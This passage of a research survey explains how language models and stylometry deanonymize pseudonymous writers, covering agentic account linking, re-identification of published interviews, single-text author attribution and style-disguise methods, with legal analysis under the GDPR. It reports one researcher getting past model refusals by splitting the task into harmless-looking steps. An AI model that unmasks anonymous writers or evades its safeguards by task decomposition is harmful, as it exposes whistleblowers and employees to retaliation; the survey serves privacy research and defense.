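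The researchers could not tell how much of this success came from the model and how much from the search engine. In a separate experiment they therefore built a system that works without the web, on two fixed collections. It starts from a known person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's account among some 89,000 on Hacker News, much as an employer might look for an employee's pseudonymous posts. They did not release the code. The system works in four stages:

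- **Extract.** A language model turns each person's text into a short biographical summary.
- **Search.** The program converts the summaries into embeddings and lists the accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
- **Reason.** Language models compare the listed accounts with the profile and choose one or none.
- **Calibrate.** The program gives each choice a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold.

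For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to a fixed list of 332 professional attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. It counts the attributes that two profiles share and gives rare ones more weight:

$$w_f = \frac{1}{\log(1 + c_f)}$$

Here *c* is the number of people with attribute *f*. With natural logarithms, an employer that nine people mention has a weight of 0.43 and one that 9,999 people mention has a weight of 0.11. The table shows recall for 987 LinkedIn profiles.

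| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system found the accounts of about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. With so few mistakes, one more or less can change the threshold a lot, so the 45.1% recall is less exact than it looks. When Lermen and colleagues studied how the number of accounts affects the results, they reported 33.0% recall at the same precision with all 89,000 accounts.

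Increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts only reduced recall from 68.3% to 55.2% at 90% precision. A biographical summary can contain several rare facts, and few strangers will share all of them.

How much a person reveals matters more. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the site's main film forum and in smaller ones. Their system tried to match each user's two sets of posts using only opinions about films.

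| Films the user discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

This attack rarely exposes a person who mentions one film, but it exposes about half of those who mention ten or more. Posts accumulate under one username, so the risk to an account grows over time even if no single post is careless.

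Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on what people said and made little use of writing style. Researchers in authorship attribution usually try to remove the influence of content from their tests. Lermen and colleagues left combining the two approaches to future work. An attacker who did so could use personal details to produce a short list of possible writers and style to choose among them, as in the example of the nurse.

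### How far the results apply to careful writers

The people in the LinkedIn tests had published the link to their own identity, so they had little reason to watch what they wrote. Their posts probably contain more about their jobs and cities than a whistleblower's would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall may therefore be lower for ordinary pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for those accounts, so that any name the system gives is likely to be right whatever the setting.

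Precision depends on the number of correct names as well as the number of wrong ones, so it can fall even if the number of wrong names stays the same. The agent named 226 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. Suppose it tried 338 people who were more cautious, named only 23 of them correctly, and still made 25 mistakes. Its precision would be 48%, and the attacker would have no easy way to notice the drop because they have no list of correct answers.

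Real searches also include people who have no account to find. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and added 5,000 users who had only one part. They report that the system could keep 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. Among a million people, 100 would have a match, and the system would have to find nine of them while naming only one person wrongly. A test on 5,000 people without a match is far too small to measure such a low error rate. The film and LinkedIn results are better evidence, but only for the easier case in which everyone has a match.

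Most language models were probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts, so a model may sometimes identify a person from memory, without any search. More reasoning improved performance in several of the tests, which suggests that memory doesn't fully explain the results.

### The interview participants

The LinkedIn tests used people who had not tried to hide, but researchers also tested the attack on interviews with people who may have expected anonymity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published these 1,250 interviews on December 4, 2025, after removing some identifying details. In them, an AI program asked professionals how they use AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

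In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) studied interviews in which scientists described a recent project from the first idea to the final result. Li used a language model to select the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for each publication. For six interviews, the agent found a paper or thesis that matched in method, timeline, team and results, and Li confirmed each match by hand. Some of the matches were dissertations, which have only one author, whereas a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li broke the task into harmless-looking steps, which got around the safeguards that might have made the model refuse.

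Later teams searched the same interviews again. One of them applied Li's method to all 1,250.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, January 2026 | 24 scientists | 6 | Li found the publication and checked it by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues, February 2026 | 33 scientists | 9 | The agent named a person and the researchers judged the name correct |
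| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), May | All 1,250 | 53 | The evidence pointed to one person or a small group |
| Wen and Li, October 2026 | All 1,250 | 43 | The agent named the same person in at least three of four runs |

In the last two rows, the estimated share of identifiable participants is 3–4%, with a higher rate among scientists than among office workers. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against the real names, so all four counts are estimates. Repeated runs catch an agent's random errors but not a wrong inference it makes every time.

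A match could hurt participants because, according to Li, some doubted their own technical skills, and others criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Li reported the findings to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li notes that the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

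To test attacks on people whose identities were known, Wen and Li had a language model write 822 artificial interviews about real people who had once answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The model drew on public web pages about each person. In 300 judgments, volunteers could not distinguish these interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 attack setups each identified 47–48% of the people.

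The agents had the most difficulty finding a page that named the person. The best setup found one for only 53% of the interviews, but once a search returned such a page, the agents identified the person in 91% of cases. Professors were easiest to identify. On average, the attackers named 51% of them with high confidence, compared with 6% of actors. Usually only one person matches a given university, research field and list of papers, whereas many actors share the credits of a film. These figures are weak evidence about the average employee, since the sample consists largely of journalists, filmmakers, company founders and other people with a public career.

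Hiding names did little to protect the people in the interviews. After Wen and Li masked every name that a standard tool could find, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of 143 interviews. Attackers had already identified the people in all 143 before the masking, so the figure measures how well masking protects exposed people, not how many people are exposed. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of years. Removing identifying details before publishing therefore means checking combinations of facts as well as names.

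### When a text counts as personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An unsigned complaint is personal data if it relates to its author and somebody could reasonably identify that author. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on both conditions in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* on September 4, 2025.

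The case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency responsible for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with a random code in place of each name, and kept the key. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, decided in their favor, but a lower court annulled that decision.

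The Court of Justice agreed with the supervisor that the comments related to their authors. Personal opinions express a person's thinking, so they are necessarily closely linked to that person, and a regulator doesn't also have to examine their purpose or effect. By the same reasoning, a complaint about a manager relates to the employee who wrote it.

Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder of the text or someone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A means doesn't count if the law forbids it or if it would require disproportionate time, cost and labor. The Court rejected the supervisor's view that data with codes in place of names are always personal data for everyone. The comments were personal data for the board, which had the key, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could not identify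 the writers by other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other information.

The board still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments. According to the Court's press release on *EDPS v SRB* (2025), that duty arises when an organization collects the data, and depends on whether that organization can identify the person. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets their definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

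The judgment doesn't discuss stylometry or language models, though both are relevant to the test. If an attempt to identify an interview participant costs 50 cents and takes four minutes, it is hard to call the effort disproportionate. A text that was anonymous when identification took an investigator several days may therefore become personal data. However, such attempts succeeded for only 3–4% of the interviews, and the Court has not explained how likely success must be.

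The same complaint could be personal data for one reader and not for another. The employer could probably identify the writer by reasonable means, because it has 40 names, their personnel files and years of their email, while a stranger with none of these probably could not. The website probably can't treat the complaint as impersonal just because a stranger couldn't identify the writer, because the Court also held that impersonal data can become personal when an organization makes them available to others who have the means to identify someone.

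This test determines who has legal duties, but it is a poor guide to the danger a writer faces, because a stalker may use an illegal method that the Court would not count as a likely means of identification.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an addition to the definition, saying it wanted to take account of the ruling. The privacy association IAPP reported that a leaked draft from the Council, which represents the member states, removed the addition in February 2026. The member states announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Four days later the European Parliament still had no position, as Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*,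 so negotiations on a final text could not yet begin.

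## Language models that name an author from a single text

A classifier like BertAA can name only people whose writing an attacker has collected, labeled and used for training. An attacker with a general language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can skip those steps. The model's developer has already trained it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, where posts, papers and stories usually carry a name or username. If that text included enough of one person's writing, the model's parameters may connect the name with the person's subjects, opinions and style. The attacker then only has to paste in an unsigned text and ask who wrote it.

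BERT was also pretrained on general text, but the attacker supplies the candidate authors' names during fine-tuning, whereas a general model learns names in pretraining.

### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this attack on 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text at a time, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. They told each model to list revealing features with quotations, weigh them in an argument, name the author, and give a confidence between 0 and 1.

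Most of the texts were 15,136 peer reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one was ever public, so no model could have memorized the answers. Only Hal Daumé III, a researcher on the team who had been a program chair of the conference, handled these reviews. The team also used 398 confidential reviews volunteered by the six people who wrote them, and four sets of public texts that appeared after September 22, 2026. The team removed bylines and names but left in references to the writer's own work.

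Desai and colleagues compared two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person, counting any co-author as correct for papers. Except for the 2020 reviews, the table leaves out texts that an AI-text detector labeled as machine-written, including about half of the journal reviews.

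| Texts | Number | Fable | Opus | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other confidential reviews | 396 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Journal reviews | 789 | 39.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 24.1 | 9.9 |
| Language research papers | 90 | 57.3 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 10.1 |
| Stories | 191 | 34.6 | 21.5 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 |
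| Reddit comments | 1,230 | 31.8 | 17.2 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

A random guess among the 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models were not given the list. The 55.5% figure counts answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct; with exact matching, it is 50.2%. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months after Opus 5.5, was nearly twice as accurate on Reddit comments. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five that anyone can download and run privately, was far less accurate.

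Someone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer could also use the conference's published list of reviewers. When Desai and colleagues added its 3,672 names to the instructions for 2,000 of the reviews, Fable's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1% because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

An attacker can use Fable's stated confidence to decide which answers to trust. On the public texts, Fable gave at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Accepting only those answers would give an attacker about 22% recall at 87% precision, compared with 27% accuracy from accepting every answer. Only 0.3% of Fable's answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek's confidence was useless, averaging 43% although only 5% of its answers were right.

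The attack is also cheap. Desai and colleagues estimate that their experiments on human authors cost about $2,700, or roughly three cents per answer, though this leaves out some runs. The models rarely refused texts sent through the companies' programming interfaces. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, compared with 14 through the programming interface.

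### Writers with a large public record

Fable's accuracy on Reddit depended heavily on how much the user had posted. The table gives this accuracy in percent, with comments grouped by how many times the user had posted or commented in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026.

| User's posts in the forum | None | 1–50 | 51–200 | 201–500 | More than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | 2.1 | 12.8 | 33.1 | 53.6 | 68.9 |
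| Opus | 0.0 | 7.2 | 18.4 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| Number of comments tested | 47 | 569 | 254 | 223 | 165 |

The comments had at least 200 words and came from 32 forums where people write at length, so their writers are easier to identify than those of average Reddit comments. Fable named the writers of 79% of the comments in a C++ programming forum but only 13% in an anthropology forum. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may favor programming forums when they choose training data.

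A model that names the Reddit username behind a text endangers people who have a well-used account and post something sensitive from a new account or on another site. Once the model has connected the new text to the old username, an attacker can search years of posts for the personal details that lead to a real name. Naming the username behind an ordinary Reddit comment doesn't expose anyone by itself, because the comment already shows it.

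Fiction showed the same pattern. Fable correctly identified who wrote all 34 stories by writers whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads. For writers with no Goodreads profile, it was correct about 4% of the time.

Desai and colleagues estimated how much of a person's writing a model had processed by giving it only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They could not count the writing directly because AI companies don't publish their training data. Fable named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, and was right about 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of posts. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question about their own name. A low rating is reassuring only about that model,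 since a later one may have been trained on more of the person's writing.

Results also depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, grouped by each model's own familiarity ratings.

| Familiarity with the account | Fable, low effort | Fable, maximum effort | Opus, low effort | Opus, maximum effort |
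|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| A little | 8.0% | 38.2% | 11.2% | 33.6% |
| Moderate | 69.7% | 84.9% | 61.0% | 76.0% |
| High | 88.1% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 87.8% |

More reasoning effort helped most with accounts that the models rated a little familiar. For Fable, that group had only 19 accounts, so the 38.2% is rough. The accuracies for ICML and for Reddit generally come from each company's default setting, and an attacker who pays for more reasoning may do better.

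### Memory, topic and luck

Training on the texts themselves can't explain the results on the ICML reviews, which were never public, or Opus's results on the public texts, which all appeared after its release. Fable came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts, but its training data ended in June 2026.

Account information can also reveal the author. In an early run through Claude Code, the model quoted the account owner's email address while identifying a text the owner had written. The researchers therefore moved nearly all their tests to interfaces that don't pass on such details. A logged-in writer who tests an anonymous draft in a chatbot could get a frightening result for the same reason.

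Subject matter was harder to rule out as an explanation. For the journal reviews, Desai and colleagues gave Opus only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper and asked who had reviewed it. It was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 28.4% when it had the review. For 34 recent papers, five topic keywords were enough to name an author 12% of the time, the title and abstract 53%, and the full text 76%. Topic therefore helps a lot in identifying a paper's authors but hardly at all in identifying a reviewer.

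The models may have relied on more than style, since a review also contains its writer's opinions, expertise and favorite references. When journal reviewers cited their own work, Fable named them 80% of the time, compared with 17% for the other reviews. It correctly identified the writer of one review in *Nature Sustainability* from his description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, his specialist position on economic growth and happiness, and his British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. The study therefore measures how much a whole text reveals. Having an AI rewrite the text lowered accuracy but did not remove the danger.

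When the researchers ran the Reddit test five times, Fable's overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. In all five runs, it named the correct author for about 25% of the comments and was wrong on about 63%. It was right on the remaining 12% in some runs but not others, so an attacker can repeat the question and check whether the same name comes back.

### Five candidates and an abstract

Double-blind review also hides authors from reviewers. The 2019 study of ACL and EMNLP papers identified authors mostly from reference lists, but Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, used only titles and abstracts. They collected about 25,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, removed those with an earlier version in a large preprint archive, and analyzed more than 12,000. For each paper, a model ranked five names: the last author and four other researchers, usually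 specialists in the same topic.

Qwen2.5-72B, a downloadable model from 2024, ranked the true author first among five candidates 42.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When the other four candidates came from random fields, the score rose to 68.5%. A similar model, Llama 3, scored 37.0% on a second, more closely matched set of specialists. Most of the identifying information therefore comes from the subject, as in the topic test on Opus, but some remains when all five candidates work on similar problems. Gloire and Mitra attribute this remainder to how researchers frame their problems.

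They also recruited 20 graduate researchers, who each judged five papers and ranked the true author first 11% of the time. The paper describes the model as nearly four times as accurate, but the human figure is suspiciously low. Random guessing would rank the true author first in 20% of cases and last in 20%, yet the participants ranked the true author last in 39%. Something other than a lack of clues must have misled them or distorted the scores. Random guessing is a safer baseline, and the model was twice as accurate as that.

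Given a list of five names, models picked out the most and least published authors of each paper about equally well. Models identify mainly familiar people when they have to produce the name themselves, but a list lets them reject people whose known work doesn't fit the abstract, even if they have little information about the true author.

### Stylometric measurements in a prompt

An attacker who has writing samples can put them in the prompt with the unsigned text. Zhang and Zhang (2026) report in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* that simply asking a model to compare two texts often works badly. When they asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to compare pairs of news articles, it repeatedly reported large differences in style, even between articles written in the same formal manner.

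The SALA method gives a language model measurements of two texts to reason from. For each text, a program calculates the average word and sentence length, the share of words that occur only once, the number of function words and punctuation marks, and a readability score. The model adds its own judgment of the tone and a summary of the style. It then estimates from both sets of results how likely it is that the same person wrote the two texts.

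In the first test, half of the articles were by one or more targeted journalists and half by other people. The table gives F1 scores. With one target, coin-flipping would score 0.5.

| Targets | Known articles per target | Model alone | SALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.654 | 0.674 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.681 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.243 | 0.312 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.198 | 0.595 |

The measurements helped much more when the attacker had many samples to average. The gains leveled off at about 300 articles. With ten targets, SALA's F1 fell to 0.363.

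In the second test, SALA had to find possible authors itself before comparing their articles with the unsigned one. Using web search and the model's own knowledge, it included the true author in a list of 20 candidates only 1.2% of the time and never identified anyone correctly. When the researchers gave it a database of journalists and their articles, the list contained the true author 78.1% of the time. SALA's first choice was right 7.8% of the time, and the true author was among its top three 15.6% of the time.

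These results are weak for an attack that uses up to 500 articles per person. In VALLA, a plain n-gram classifier identified the right journalist among 50 about 77% of the time on Reuters stories, with at most 100 articles from each. The tests are not directly comparable, but Zhang and Zhang did not include a trained classifier, so their study gives no evidence that SALA would beat one. Part of the problem may be that SALA counts a text's function words without recording which ones they are, so it would miss the difference between Hamilton's "upon" and Madison's "whilst".

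### Scoring authorship by log-probabilities

A language model can also compare texts through the probabilities it assigns to their tokens, without being prompted for a judgment. A text should be easier for the model to predict when it has just processed another text by the same person. In 2025, *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* turned this idea into a method that needs no training on labeled authors. It uses one unchanged model for all candidates and puts the candidate's text in the prompt, whereas the perplexity methods described earlier train a separate model or output layer for each candidate.

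The first step removes the influence of subject matter. A model rewrites both the unsigned text *t* and a candidate's known text *t*ₐ in a neutral style, producing *N*(*t*) and *N*(*t*ₐ). The prompt then contains the neutral and original versions of the known text, as an example of how to turn one into the other, followed by the neutral version of the unsigned text. Finally, the program calculates how probable the actual unsigned text is as the next step:

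$$s(t \mid t_a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\big(t_i \mid N(t_a),\, t_a,\, N(t),\, t_1 \dots t_{i-1}\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the unsigned text and *t*ᵢ is the *i*th token. The neutral version already supplies the content, so the model mostly has to predict style.

Suppose the complaint contains the sentence "Management never got back to us, obviously," and its neutral version is "The managers did not reply." If the example is an email in which Employee 17 ends a sentence with "obviously", the model might give that word a probability of 30%. With an email by Employee 23, who never does this, it might give 5%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −1.20 and −3.00. If the other eight tokens are equally probable in both cases, the average log probability over the nine tokens is 0.2 higher for Employee 17. Over the whole complaint, about 650 tokens, this one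 word would change the average by less than 0.003, so the method depends on many small differences.

A candidate's score is the average over all their known texts, and the program picks the candidate with the highest score. If the author may be missing from the list, the program also has to decide when the best score is too low to name anyone. Some texts are harder to predict than others whoever the candidate is, so before making that decision it subtracts the text's mean score over all candidates and divides by the standard deviation.

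The researchers compared the method with networks trained to produce authorship embeddings. The table gives closed-set accuracy in percent. The two Llama models have one billion and eight billion parameters.

| Test | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate emails (2011) | 22.6 | 21.5 | 19.8 |
| Fiction (2012) | 44.1 | 71.4 | 57.1 |
| Fan fiction (2018) | 52.2 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
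| Fan fiction (2019) | 72.4 | 89.0 | 76.1 |

On fiction, the larger model did much better than the trained networks. When the true author might not be among the candidates, it scored 76.1% on the 2019 collection, compared with 60.6% for the best network. In verification tests, a method that used the probabilities from a model with 24 billion parameters had an average F1 of 74.9%. Directly asking a model of that size whether two texts had the same author gave 57.3% at best, so a model's probabilities contained information about authorship that was missing from its answers.

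The emails are closest to the company's case, and there the advantage was small and a larger model did not help. The researchers attribute this to faulty messages and uneven groups of candidates in that collection. They also note that trained networks are much faster to use, because the log-probability method runs the language model again for every pair of texts. Comparing a single complaint with 200 emails from each of 40 employees takes 8,000 runs, after generating a neutral version of each of the 8,001 texts.

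### Which attack threatens whom

The choice between these methods depends mainly on what the attacker has.

| | Trained CNN or BERT | General model asked for a name | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing needed from each candidate | Thousands of words, labeled | None, if the model's training data contained enough | At least one text |
| Computation | Minutes to hours of training, then almost none | A few cents per text | One run for every known text |
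| Whom it can name | People on the list | Anyone with a large public record | People on the list |
| Explanation | Influential parts of the text, with extra analysis | Written reasons | A probability for each token |

The reasons a model gives for naming an author are easy to follow, which could make them persuasive in a disciplinary hearing. Desai and colleagues had Gemini check the outside facts in a sample of explanations by four models, and its web searches supported 95.9% of those facts. But a fact about a researcher can be true without having led the model to the name. A model can also give equally fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and the study's instructions required a list of clues every time.

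Suppose a payroll clerk who has published nothing and has no active account online wrote the complaint. Asking a general model to name the clerk would be almost useless. Fable was right about only 2% of comments by users with no recent posts in the forum, and it named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 for familiarity. But the clerk's employer has roughly 30,000 tokens of the clerk's email. With even less text per person, VALLA's n-gram classifier usually identified which of 21 students had written a text in a new genre, and it did far better than BERT. The main danger to the clerk is therefore a trained classifier, probably one that counts n-grams, although it would probably be less accurate among 40 employees than among 21 students.

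If a colleague who has written a technical blog for ten years writes the complaint instead, anyone who finds it can try to identify them for a few cents, without access to the company's mail server. The employer can also add the staff list to the prompt, as the researchers did with the ICML reviewers.

An employer might now start by giving one of the strongest 2026 models the complaint and samples of all 40 employees' emails, but nobody in these studies tested that combination. Desai and colleagues supplied no samples, Zhang and Zhang used a model from 2025, and the log-probability researchers used models with at most 24 billion parameters. The clerk's risk from general models may therefore be higher than these results suggest. If the complaint stays online, the employer can also test it again whenever a stronger model appears.

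## Disguising a writing style

A writer can try to change the style of a text before publishing it, which researchers call obfuscation. A good disguise makes the author harder to identify, keeps the meaning and still reads like ordinary prose. Making the author harder to identify is easy if the text doesn't have to keep its meaning or read naturally. In *ER-AE*, Bo, Fung and colleagues (2019) replaced every word of some Yelp reviews with a random one. A classifier's accuracy among 100 reviewers fell from 55% to 1.9%, but the reviews became gibberish.

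To measure how well a change hides the author, researchers run the same attribution program on the text before and after the change. The goal is for the program's accuracy to fall to that of random guessing. To check whether the meaning is preserved, they usually compute a similarity score. Meteor, a score from machine translation, matches the words of the two versions, counts synonyms as matches, and gives 1 if the versions are identical. Other scores compare embeddings of the two versions. Similarity scores can stay high when one changed word reverses the meaning of a sentence, so some teams also ask people to judge. To measure how naturally a text reads, researchers can ask readers or have a language model calculate how probable its words are.

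### Hiding or imitating a style by hand

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt challenged the assumption that authors don't try to disguise their writing in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012). People can hide their own habits or imitate somebody else's. In the earlier *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Brennan and Greenstadt found that hiding reduced attribution accuracy to the level of random guessing, while imitation succeeded 68–91% of the time, depending on the attribution method. The participants knew nothing about stylometry and spent only 30 to 40 minutes on the task.

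Researchers who later repeated the 2012 experiment reached the same conclusion but suspected that disguise protects writers less than the original results suggested. Someone who writes a new passage for an experiment may change the subject as well as the style, and a new subject lowers a classifier's accuracy even without any disguise. The original experiments also predate BERT, so they provide little evidence about current classifiers.

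Imitating another person's style can put the blame on that person. In the invented Delta example, Employee 17's 500-word complaint contained "but" four times and "to" 17 times. Removing two uses of "but" and three of "to" would raise Employee 17's Delta from 0.42 to 1.08 and lower Employee 23's from 1.25 to 0.08, making Employee 23 the closer match. Real versions of Delta compare the frequencies of hundreds of words, so five changes would not be enough, but thoroughly imitating a colleague's style would have the same effect.

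Language models can now imitate a person's writing style. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. It attributed at least one imitation to the real user for 74 of 166 accounts that were very familiar to the model and that it had already identified from real comments. The test doesn't show whether the imitations would fool human readers.

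### Translating a text and back

The simplest automatic disguise is to translate a text into another language and back. Wang tried this with German and an offline translation program in the 17-author simulation of the Machine Zone case. Only a few words changed, but the true author fell from first to third in the classifier's ranking. This was a single trial against a simple classifier, and third place among 17 would still attract an employer's attention. The translation also introduced errors, such as changing "a one of a kind product" to "an asing product".

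In *A4NT*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017) translated 745 blog sentences through chains of two to five languages, then checked whether a classifier could still tell teenage bloggers from adults. The most effective chain lowered the classifier's F1 score only from 0.90 to 0.81.

### A translator trained against a classifier

Shetty and colleagues built their own network to rewrite sentences by one kind of author in the style of another. An ordinary translation program learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but hardly anyone has written the same blog post twice, once as a teenager and once as an adult. They therefore trained the rewriting network against a classifier that tries to recognize adult writing. For a teenager's sentence *s* and its rewritten version *s′*, the loss is

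$$L = -w_1 \ln p(\text{adult} \mid s') - w_2 \ln P(s \mid s') - w_3 \ln M(s')$$

The first term is small when the classifier labels the new sentence as an adult's. The second is small when another network, which translates in the opposite direction, could easily recover the original sentence, a sign that the meaning has survived. The third penalizes ungrammatical output using *M*, the probability that a language model assigns to the new sentence. The constants *w* balance the three terms. The classifier keeps learning to detect rewritten sentences during training, so the rewriting network has to keep improving.

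The method was tested on blogs and on speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, using classifiers trained separately on real text. The table gives F1 scores for whole documents.

| What the classifier had to tell | Original text | Rewritten text | Guessing | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogger's age group | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Blogger's gender | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Obama or Trump | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

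The disguise also worked on a classifier of a different design, whose F1 for age fell from 0.87 to 0.43. Human judges ranked the network's version closest in meaning to the original for 59% of sentences and a version translated through other languages closest for 44%, with ties counting for both.

The network changed the meaning of some sentences. It turned an adult's "wife" into a "crush", and a stated belief that love is all you need into a denial. It distorted the speeches most. Obama's "we can do better than that" became "we will do that better than anybody", and a sentence about democracy ended in "horrible horrible trade deals".

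The score of 0.00 on the speeches means the classifier was always wrong. Because there were only two possible authors, an attacker who knows that the text is disguised can reverse each answer to find the true author. The speeches were also the only test of identity, so the study provides little evidence about hiding one employee among 40.

### Differentially private rewriting

Bo and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds against any attacker, including one with a better classifier than theirs. They used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a program's output can reveal about its input. A rewriting program satisfies it if, for any two input texts *t*₁ and *t*₂ and any output,

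$$P(\text{output} \mid t_1) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{output} \mid t_2)$$

If ε is 0.1, no output is more than about 1.1 times as probable for one text as for another. An attacker who has the output learns almost nothing about which text produced it or about its author's style. But the limit also removes meaning, because a complaint about managers and a cake recipe must have nearly the same probability of producing any given output. A program that keeps the meaning therefore needs a much larger ε.

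ER-AE rewrites a text one word at a time. A neural network estimates how likely each of 20,000 words is to fit next. The program draws from these probabilities five times to make a shortlist. It then chooses at random between the shortlist and all the remaining words, favoring the shortlist, and picks a random word from the chosen group. This produced a suitable word about 74% of the time in one example and 68% in another. The usual method, which chooses directly among all 20,000 words, did so less than 0.2% of the time.

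The guarantee for a text of *l* words is *l* × (ε + ln 20,000). Bo and colleagues set ε to 3, which gives 12.9 per word. One word of output can therefore be about 400,000 times as probable for one input as for another. For 50 words, the longest input the program accepts, the ratio can reach 281 digits. The guarantee is mathematically valid but rules out almost nothing, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

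On the Yelp reviews, ER-AE reduced the accuracy of identifying the writer among 100 reviewers from 55% to 9.8%, which is still almost ten times better than guessing. The rewritten reviews scored 0.75 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where identical texts score 1. One reviewer's "exactly what you pay for" became "occult what you pay for". Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does poorly on long texts, and the 500-word complaint is ten times the method's maximum length.

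### Altering the attacker's samples

*UPTON* (Wang, Le and Lee, 2022) alters the signed texts an attacker would train a classifier on and leaves the anonymous text unchanged. A website would make these changes to its users' posts before publishing them.

The website trains its own BERT classifier on the posts. For each author, it finds the other author whose style the classifier most easily confuses with theirs. It then replaces words in all of the first author's posts with synonyms, starting with the words that matter most to the classifier, until the classifier attributes the posts to the second author. The posts keep their authors' real names, so an attacker who trains a classifier on them learns to connect the first author's name with the second author's style.

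Wang, Le and Lee tested this against RoBERTa-based classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered texts. In the last column, half of the attacker's training texts were older, unaltered ones.

| Collection | No posts altered | All posts altered | Half altered |
|---|---|---|---|
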